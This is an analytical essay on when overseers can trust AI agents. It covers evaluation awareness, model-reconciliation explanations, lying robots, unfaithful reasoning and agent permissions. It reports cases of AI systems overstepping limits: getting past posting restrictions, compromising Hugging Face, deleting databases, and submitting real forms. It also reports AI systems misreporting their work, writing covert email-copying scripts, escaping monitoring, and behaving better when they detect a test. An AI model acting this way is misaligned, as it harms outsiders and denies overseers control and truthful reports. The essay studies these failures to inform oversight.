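The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they treated genuine warnings as tricks. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and telling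 them the wrong one lowered it substantially. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matching of test cases to real ones is approximate and that six models are a small sample.

Another experiment suggests that tests can also make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative, since it comes from one environment and a few days' work. But it fits peralice's observation that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark designed to detect cheating, yet seemed to exploit weak grading about as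 often on other work.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness can cause a developer to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. An overseer therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score. According to Infobae, OpenAI also found that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

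This limits Shen's argument. A system that always gives the same output for the same input can still behave differently in tests than in real work, because the inputs differ. A much simpler machine than a language model could do this. If the delivery robot's planner avoided the records room only when its camera detected a person nearby, the robot would take a permitted detour every time an engineer staged a blockage and stood watching. Even after 12,000 clean departures of that kind, the overseer would have learned almost nothing about where the robot goes when the corridor is empty.

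## Evidence from explanations

A record of past departures shows how often the delivery robot has been right, but not why it has turned left today. If the overseer asks and it answers that crates are blocking the corridor, she can judge that reason as well as the robot's record.

Jacovi and colleagues use the term "intrinsic trust" for trust based on a system's reasoning. They compare it to a patient's trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies to support his claims. A person gains intrinsic trust only if she understands how the system really reached its decision and that reasoning matches her own idea of good reasoning.

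She therefore needs some idea of good reasoning to begin with. A small decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a short series of simple questions, is easy to follow. But a layperson reading one for a difficult medical task can't tell whether its questions are the right ones, so she gains no intrinsic trust. A little knowledge can be enough, though. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies if he knows that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. Someone who doesn't know how a program classifies texts may still be sure that the number of commas should make no difference.

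An explanation can also be accurate and clear but irrelevant to the contract. The overseer can't tell from "The corridor is blocked" whether the robot will stay out of the personnel records room. If the explanation were "The records room is quicker," she would know to press the stop button. Jacovi and colleagues would count this second explanation as successful, because they think explanations should also make people distrust a system that cannot keep its contract.

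They go too far in writing that a system is more trustworthy when its decision process matches what the user thinks it should be, because matching a mistaken idea does not make a system more reliable. An overseer who believes that robots should never use lifts would object to a sensible detour by lift and approve of a robot that waited all day in front of the crates.

### Finding the smallest explanation

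*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* shows how a robot could work out what to tell a person about its plan. Earlier planning systems justified a plan in terms of their own model, which helps only a listener who already shares that model. In model reconciliation, the robot starts with its own model, an estimate of the listener's model, and a plan that is the best one in its own model. It then looks for changes to the listener's model that would make the same plan the best one there too, and explains the plan by telling the listener those changes. Every change must agree with the robot's model, so the robot tells the listener only what is true according to that model.

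Suppose the overseer's map shows three permitted routes of 30, 40 and 50 steps. The robot takes the longest because crates block the corridor on the 30-step route and cleaners have closed the lobby on the 40-step route. Someone has also moved a printer, which affects none of the routes. The robot adds different combinations of these three facts to her map and works out the best route each time.

| Facts added to the overseer's map | Best route on her map | Extra steps on the robot's route |
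|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 30 steps | 20 |
| Crates in the corridor | Lobby, 40 steps | 10 |
| Lobby closed | Corridor, 30 steps | 20 |
| Crates in the corridor and lobby closed | Detour, 50 steps | 0 |

If the robot mentioned only the crates, she would wonder why it had not gone through the lobby. The two facts together are a minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes the robot's plan the best on her map. The robot leaves out the printer because it makes no difference.

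The search can take a long time because ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations. The algorithm saves time by first trying facts about the actions in the robot's plan or in the plan she expected.

The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block and drive off. Her model of the robot lacks three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a crouch, and tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. Fetch needs to tell her only the first fact, because that is enough to make its plan the best one in her model.

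A minimal explanation can stop working when the overseer learns more. Suppose the caretaker tells her about a new door that opens up a 35-step route. The robot's 50-step detour looks odd again, although the robot already knew that the new door was too narrow to fit through. The robot could avoid this by giving what the paper calls a monotonic explanation, which still holds whatever else she learns from the robot's model, but it may have to tell her more.

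Explaining also takes effort, which Zahedi, Verma and colleagues count along with the effort of carrying out the plan. In their framework, a robot that follows its own best plan gives no explanation, and it can do this when its supervisor's trust is high. The supervisor would then receive the fewest explanations when she was watching the robot least.

Model reconciliation assumes that the robot knows what the overseer believes and that the overseer can plan as well as the robot. A more serious limitation is that it compares the robot's model only with the overseer's, not with the building itself. If a dirty lens adds nonexistent crates to the robot's model of an empty corridor, the robot will sincerely give a short and complete explanation for avoiding the corridor.

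### When an explanation gives warrant

An explanation warrants trust in a departure only if it is true and the robot is less likely to give it when the departure is unsound. A robot that leaves its route to get into the records room, for example, may truthfully report that the corridor is blocked, but this doesn't make the departure sound. A false explanation could still be a useful signal if the robot gave it mostly when its departures were sound, but the overseer would then be relying on how often the explanation had accompanied sound departures, not on the reason it gave.

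Suppose the robot says "the corridor is blocked" on 90 per cent of its sound departures and 75 per cent of its unsound ones. Suppose it could instead send a camera image that shows her the crates, and that it does so on 90 per cent of sound departures and 9 per cent of unsound ones. The average results below use the same values as before: 100 points for a success, a loss of 200 for a failure, and 50 for stopping the robot.

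| Evidence | Sound departures | Unsound departures | Chance that the departure is sound | Average result if she lets it continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The turn alone | 60 | 40 | 60% | −20 |
| The statement | 54 | 30 | 64% | −7 |
| The image | 54 | 3.6 | 94% | +81 |

The statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 (90 divided by 75), so she should still stop the robot. The image has a ratio of 10, which takes her well past the 83 per cent she needs. A statement that the robot makes on 90 per cent of sound departures would take her past 83 per cent only if the robot made it on fewer than 27 per cent of unsound ones.

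The robot's statement that it turned left because of crates is weak evidence, because the same fault can cause both the turn and the statement. A robot that wrongly detects crates will turn left and report crates. If the overseer has an image, she can see whether the supposed crates are just a smudge on the lens. As with the maintenance calendar, she still has to watch where the robot goes.

She can also learn from a missing image. Six sound departures and about 36 unsound ones come without an image, so the chance that such a departure is sound is 14 per cent. If she lets the robot continue only when it sends an image, she averages 68 points per departure. She would average 50 if she stopped it every time, and 80 if she recognised every sound departure.

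The image's value as evidence depends on how it is produced. If the robot could send last Tuesday's photograph of crates, or choose whichever picture was most likely to satisfy her, more of the unsound departures would come with images and the ratio would fall.

### How people respond to explanations

In experiments, people often accept explanations that do little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people do tasks from three datasets with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

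Earlier studies found that explanations improved results, but only when the AI alone did better than either the person or the two together. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will help. If the AI is right 90 times in 100 and the person 70 times, she can raise her score to 90 by always agreeing, without reading any explanations. Bansal and colleagues removed the benefit of always agreeing by using an AI that was no better than the participants.

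Expertise does not reliably prevent unwarranted trust either. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists, observed 11 as they used two tools for explaining models, and surveyed 197. One tool builds models that add up the separate effects of each input, which a person can inspect. The other, SHAP, divides responsibility for a model's prediction among its inputs. Participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Although they knew some of the mathematics behind the models, they therefore did not meet Jacovi and colleagues' requirement that the user understand the system's reasoning.

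The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues shows how much a layperson must do to interpret an explanation. Every participant saw a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. In some cases these signals conflicted. In one, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the map largely matched an expert's outline, but the reliability score was only 11, which a careful reader would have taken as a warning. But participants' ratings of their trust in a prediction and of its accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87), so they may not have distinguished between the two. Since everyone saw the same kind of explanation, the study can't show whether people would have done better without it.

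Studies of language models suggest that what an explanation says matters more than whether one is given. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, length alone misled participants, while the explanations that helped people in *AI, Take the Wheel* cited particular evidence in the question. Much as the overseer can check the image, a reader can check such evidence against the question, which she can't do with a fluent paragraph of general reasons.

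### Explanations designed to persuade

A robot can also use model reconciliation to deceive. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, drop the rule that every fact must come from the robot's own model. The robot then searches for whichever claims, true or false, would make its plan look best to the listener.

In their example, a robot searching a damaged building takes a roundabout route to a swimming pool. To justify the route truthfully, it has to report rubble in two places. It could also justify the route with one false statement, either that a door does not exist or that rubble blocks it. They call the first a lie of omission, because the robot denies part of its model, and the second a lie of commission, because it invents something. Similarly, if the overseer's two shorter routes both went through the same fire door, the office robot could replace its two true facts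 with the false claim that the fire door is locked.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati then drop the requirement that the plan be good. The robot starts with whatever plan it wants to carry out and searches for a model in which that plan would be the best. It could justify a trip to the charging dock as easily as a detour around crates. The overseer might be unable to think of a better route based on what the robot told her, and still have no evidence that the departure was sound.

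They stress that designers would have to program this kind of deception deliberately. That is reasonable for a planner with an explicit model, but less reassuring for a system trained on people's approval of its explanations, since such training could reward persuasive falsehoods without anyone intending it. Even a truthful minimal explanation leaves out facts and may leave the listener's other mistakes uncorrected.

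Not everyone objects to such lies. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, describe a thought experiment in which 147 people judged untrue statements within a rescue team. About 60 per cent of those with an imaginary robot teammate approved of giving it a short false explanation instead of a long true one. When the teammate was going to find out, only people with a robot teammate still approved. These were opinions about an imagined rescue, where a quick answer might save lives. An overseer has much less to gain from a convenient falsehood, and she could make truthful explanation part of the robot's contract. Chakraborti and Kambhampati similarly recommend that a system either avoid deception or get people's consent to it beforehand.

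The same participants were more tolerant of explanations that were true but did not give the real reason for the plan. One teammate explained a route by saying that two parts of the building had no connection, although this had played no part in the planning. Only 15 per cent opposed this when both teammates were human, and support was higher when a robot gave the explanation. The listener learns something about the building from such an explanation, but it doesn't help her predict what the robot will do next time.

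### Whether written reasoning shows why a model acted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an overseer may be able to read it. The reasoning is faithful if it includes the considerations that led to the answer or action. When a planner uses model reconciliation truthfully, it draws its explanation from the model that produced its plan. A language model instead generates its reasoning as text, with no guarantee that the text includes everything that influenced the result.

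Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by changing a possible influence and checking whether both the action and the reasoning change. Anthropic did this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent. Both models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to current rates, but they show that a model can write plausible reasoning that omits what changed its answer.

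If a model mentions only 25 per cent of the hints that influence its answers, a reader learns little when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not influence an answer, and that the model never mentions a hint it hasn't used. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that it influenced the answer falls only from 50 to 43 per cent. A mention would raise that chance to 100 per cent. An admission in written reasoning can therefore be good evidence of a problem even when the lack of one would be poor evidence of safety.

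Interventions can also confirm that a consideration mattered. In Hsu and Arnesen's tests, telling models the purpose of a test changed how often they respected warnings. This is stronger evidence than a written statement alone that the models' view of the purpose influenced them.

Reasoning is monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect what she needs to know from it, such as a plan to break a rule. The reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful to be monitorable. If a model can't complete a long task without writing down intermediate steps, a reader may notice the step "go through the records room" even if the model never gives a reason for it. A model that can do more without writing anything down would leave fewer such steps to read.

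Monitorability can also change between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable. An overseer who had learned to detect problems by reading an earlier model's reasoning could not assume the method would work as well with Astra.

### Explanation and monitoring

Developers often claim that explanations increase trust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue that explanations do so only if they justify the belief that a system is trustworthy and this belief leads the person to monitor it less. As an example of monitoring less without good reason, they describe a physician who stops checking a medical system's results because a new feature displays statistics about its training data.

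Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations meet this standard for the person using the system. Tests can establish how reliable a system is without explaining it, and an explanation does not make the system more accurate. Explanations are useful mainly for checking suspicious results, which is a form of monitoring. In one of their examples, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about an image of a skin lesion. He checks the explanation, sees that the system relied mostly on areas far from the lesion, and follows his own judgment.

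A patient may have a reason to trust a result that a physician reached with an AI system. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations can make the physician and the system more reliable as a pair, because a physician who doesn't trust the system completely catches some of its mistakes. The public can then trust the pair.

The camera image has the same effect in the office. The robot still fails on 40 departures in 100, and the overseer has one more thing to look at. But if she allows only departures with an image, 94 per cent of them will succeed. An employee waiting for a parcel can reasonably trust the overseer and the robot together more than the robot alone.

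Ferrario and Loi may underestimate how much an explanation can reduce the need for monitoring. If the robot sends an image whenever it leaves the usual route, the overseer doesn't have to watch it along the whole corridor. An explanation can also show where a system is reliable, as with the credit-scoring model that was usually right about salaried applicants, so that a user can check those cases less. Ferrario and Loi could reply that tests would reveal the same pattern. They also argue, plausibly, that a system nobody can explain deserves more confidence than an explainable one if the first has succeeded in many varied tests and the second has been tested on little data.

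That argument is weaker for departures with no precedent in the record. If the robot encounters its first flood, a picture of water across the corridor may be the best evidence the overseer can get. She would still need to know which route the robot planned to take around the water.

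## Deciding what an agent may do unanticipated

When the delivery robot turns left, its overseer has a few seconds to decide whether to stop it. With software, she may have no time. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* reports that in April 2026 an AI agent deleted the working database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Nobody could have weighed the evidence for it that quickly. An overseer therefore has to decide beforehand which departures an agent may make on its own, which it must ask about, and which it may not make.

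### Contract, stakes and evidence

Someone deciding what an agent may do unanticipated can begin with the contract that sets out the agent's commitments. If a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, the contract might require the agent to repair the program, leave the test alone and keep customer data private. No success rate can justify an action that breaks these commitments, so success rates are needed only for what the contract leaves open. The contract also has to state whose instructions take priority, because an agent may find other people's instructions in the files it reads.

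She can't list every possible departure, but she can then sort them by how much would be lost if one failed and whether anyone could undo the damage. She groups refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) with any unfamiliar change that affects only the agent's own copy of the program. An unfamiliar change to a shared server goes with other actions that could disrupt colleagues' work.

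Each class needs its own success rate. If an agent can ask first, the overseer can work out that rate in the same way that she decided which deliveries to check. Suppose that answering a request takes *a* points' worth of her time and that she recognises every bad proposal. As before, a failed action loses L and refusing is worth s. If a fraction f of the agent's proposals would fail, asking is worthwhile when

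f · (s + L) > a

The agent should go ahead without asking only if f is below a / (s + L).

The evidence a developer needs also depends on whether anyone will check the result. V and colleagues give the example of a patch, a small change to a program, that fixes a failing test. If the developer reads the patch before accepting it, it mainly needs to be correct and fit the surrounding code. If the agent adds the same patch without review, a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until the program fails in use. The developer then also needs to know how severe a failure would be, how easily someone could detect and reverse it, and whether the agent behaves consistently from one run to the next.

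V and colleagues suggest that every agent come with a declaration of the uses for which there is evidence. For example, an agent might have a strong record of making suggestions that developers read but no record of making unreviewed changes. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested whether it leads to better decisions. But they identify the common mistake of letting an agent work unsupervised because its supervised work was good.

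### A coding agent's permissions

While trying to make the test pass, the coding agent might find that the fault lies in a badly organised file, that an old database has filled the disk, or that a public code library contains a bug its maintainers would want to know about. It could refactor the file, delete the database or post a bug report, and the programmer may not have expected any of these actions. The comparison below uses invented losses and records, with the same values as for the delivery robot, a = 5 and s = 50.

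| Departure | Loss if it fails | Success rate needed to act without asking | Record so far | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactor a file in the agent's own copy | 10 | 91.7% | 388 of 400 | Go ahead |
| Delete a database that has a tested backup | 1,000 | 99.5% | 30 of 30 | Ask first |
| Post publicly | 20,000 | 99.975% | None | Ask first |
| Delete a database without a tested backup | 200,000 | 99.9975% | None | Leave it to a person |

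By the method used for the repaired delivery robot, 30 successful deletions out of 30 rule out only success rates below about 90 per cent. To act without asking, the agent would need about 630 deletions without a failure if there is a tested backup, and about 120,000 if there isn't, which no company is likely to collect. The company can therefore widen the agent's permissions much faster by making failures less harmful than by waiting for a longer record.

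It has to test the backup, though. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the Swedish edition of *The Challenge* lost a finished season. A newspaper's sources said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". The backup system also failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from raw footage.

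A company that takes down a public post can't make people forget what they read. OpenAI reported such a case in July.

### Permissions that failed in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During an internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions that should have kept it from posting there.

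OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behavior. Earlier models usually stopped at such a restriction, so their behavior was poor evidence of what a model that kept trying would do. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The loss was small, and the contest may have benefited, but a post containing customer data would have been equally hard to take back.

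OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on its failures, and trained it to remember instructions over longer runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve. Permissions for individual actions can fail in the same way. An agent could make 50 small changes, each within its permission to refactor, and leave the program doing something the programmer never wanted.

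Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect. If OpenAI rated it low because it timed out, the rating was too lenient, since the next such command may run. Replays also mainly test for failures that OpenAI already knew about.

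The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face began after OpenAI gave agents a set of cybersecurity problems to solve inside a test environment. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents looked for answers at Hugging Face and compromised its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, and later described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the problems.

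The permission seems to have rested on the belief that the agents could not get out. As with the locked records room, being unable to leave is not evidence that they would stay if they could. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California has since sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

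In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, so someone who measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. The misreporting is at least as serious for an overseer, because she can't build a reliable record from an agent's own account of its work.

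OpenAI has disclosed more incidents since October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover those two until months after they happened. A record of 30 clean deletions may therefore include failures that nobody has found yet.

Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes three cases at Anthropic that involved much more ordinary actions:

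- An agent working on an internal statistics project got past a paywall to obtain counts of Georgia voters, which nobody had asked it to do.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.
- An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form.

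A permission to "fill in forms" would cover both a harmless practice page and a government website where filling in a form may have legal consequences. This is a good reason to sort actions by where their effects occur. Mint also reports a more encouraging case, in which an unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack after identifying the target as a real organisation. Anthropic considered this a good sign but said it needed more tests.

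Some failures cause no harm and are easy to leave out of a record. Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 November and was unsure of the cause. An overseer who recorded only completed harm would leave this out, but she would want to know about the scripts before giving the agent access to her mailbox.

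Companies have begun to narrow their agents' permissions in response. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that several banks now limit which systems their agents can reach and how long they can run. One source said that banks also need to record what each agent did and whether a person approved it. Such records would let a bank calculate a success rate for each class of action, though they would be less useful if the approvals were automatic.

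### How often the agent should ask

An agent that asks about everything wastes its user's time. If the company made the coding agent ask before each of its 400 refactorings, the programmer would lose 2,000 points' worth of time to catch 12 failures that would each do 60 points of damage, or 720 in total. She would also get used to clicking "approve" without checking.

Anthropic tested how well people read an agent's permission requests, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. Each of 1,053 testers used the company's coding agent, and during the session Anthropic replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

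Anthropic sells the checker as part of its product, and people who know they are testing software may take less care than they would with their own files. But even the early rate is low, so making requests rarer would probably not be enough.

Suppose a database has no tested backup and one in 100 deletions the agent proposes is a mistake. If the programmer caught every mistake and approved every sound deletion, asking her to approve each one would be worth 94.5 points on average. If she caught only 13.6 per cent of the mistakes, asking would lose more than 1,600 points on average. Refusing every deletion would be worth 50. Even with a checker that caught 89 per cent of the mistakes, asking would still lose about 120 points on average, so the company should not give the agent the ability to delete that database.

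The security company Cyera is more optimistic about human approval. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of AI agents causing damage with no attacker involved. RIAMO reports that these came from a review of 7,246 public reports, 344 of them about companies, and that Cyera thinks requiring confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. This estimate depends on people reading the request and refusing it, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that many would have approved.

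Telling the agent not to do something is also weak protection. @IT reports that Jason Lemkin told a coding agent eleven times not to change anything during a code freeze, but it deleted a production database anyway and destroyed more than 1,200 records. Sergey Zhitinsky, a software executive quoted by RIAMO, proposes that the agent prepare a plan, a person approve it, and a separate program carry it out. The person would read one plan instead of dozens of commands, and the agent would never be able to delete anything itself. This suits work that someone can plan in advance, but it would often interrupt an agent that has to adjust its plan as it learns more.

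An agent also needs a default for when nobody answers. Mirsky mentions Electric Elves, an early system that could reschedule meetings without approval when its users were unavailable. That is reasonable for a meeting, which someone can move back. If nobody can reverse an action, the agent should usually wait for an answer. But waiting can also do harm. Mirsky gives the example of a self-driving car that might break the speed limit to get help for a passenger having a medical crisis. The people responsible should agree on such exceptions beforehand.

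A cautious agent is less useful, which is a fair objection from those who favor giving agents more freedom. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gave up at every obstacle would leave the difficult parts of the work to its user. But when an agent asks for permission too rarely, the people who bear the loss may never have agreed to the risk. For example, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and the Philadelphia police had not asked to receive practice tips.

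A company that estimates L from its own losses will therefore set it too low and let its agents do too much. It should count losses to outsiders in full, though it may not know what they are. The contract should also forbid some actions outright, such as entering another organisation's computers without permission, which is wrong however reliably the agent does it. Forbidding all contact with outsiders would be too strict, since the maintainers of a public code library, for example, invite bug reports from strangers. That invitation does not cover thousands of mistaken reports, so the company should consider the maintainers when it decides how good the agent's reports must be.

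### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A developer can present its evidence for a permission as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the coding agent, one claim might be that it cannot delete a database without a tested backup. The evidence could be that the agent lacks the necessary password and that engineers have tried and failed to make it obtain one. A safety case is more useful than a single test score because a critic can see which claims the conclusion depends on and try to refute the weakest. But the developer usually writes the safety case, and may overlook the same problems in the argument that it overlooked in the system.

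Outside evaluators can look for what the developer missed, if they have enough access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to its own employees'. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

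On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. If no one could, a safety case that relied on monitoring would fail.

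Critics think the access is too limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the program falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI replies that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

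Von Arx is probably right that access to employees matters, since they know which tests the company has not run, but reviewers can find problems even with limited access. The Straits Times reports that in a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A safety case that depends on those safeguards has an untested step until someone verifies the fixes.

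The developer also chooses its evaluators, which makes their independence harder to judge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. Even from an entirely independent report, a company would learn little about its own backups and passwords, so it still needs evidence for the actions its agent will take on its own systems.

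### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

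The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

Unlike a safety case or an evaluator's report, Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do, which is easier to establish than what she will do. All 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment could have refused the dangerous command, but 910 did not. Warning them about automation bias might have helped a little, but a company can find out only by measuring. It could occasionally mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests in with the real ones and count how many of the imitations its overseers refuse. If they refuse one in seven, the company should not treat their approval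 as a safeguard against deleting a database.
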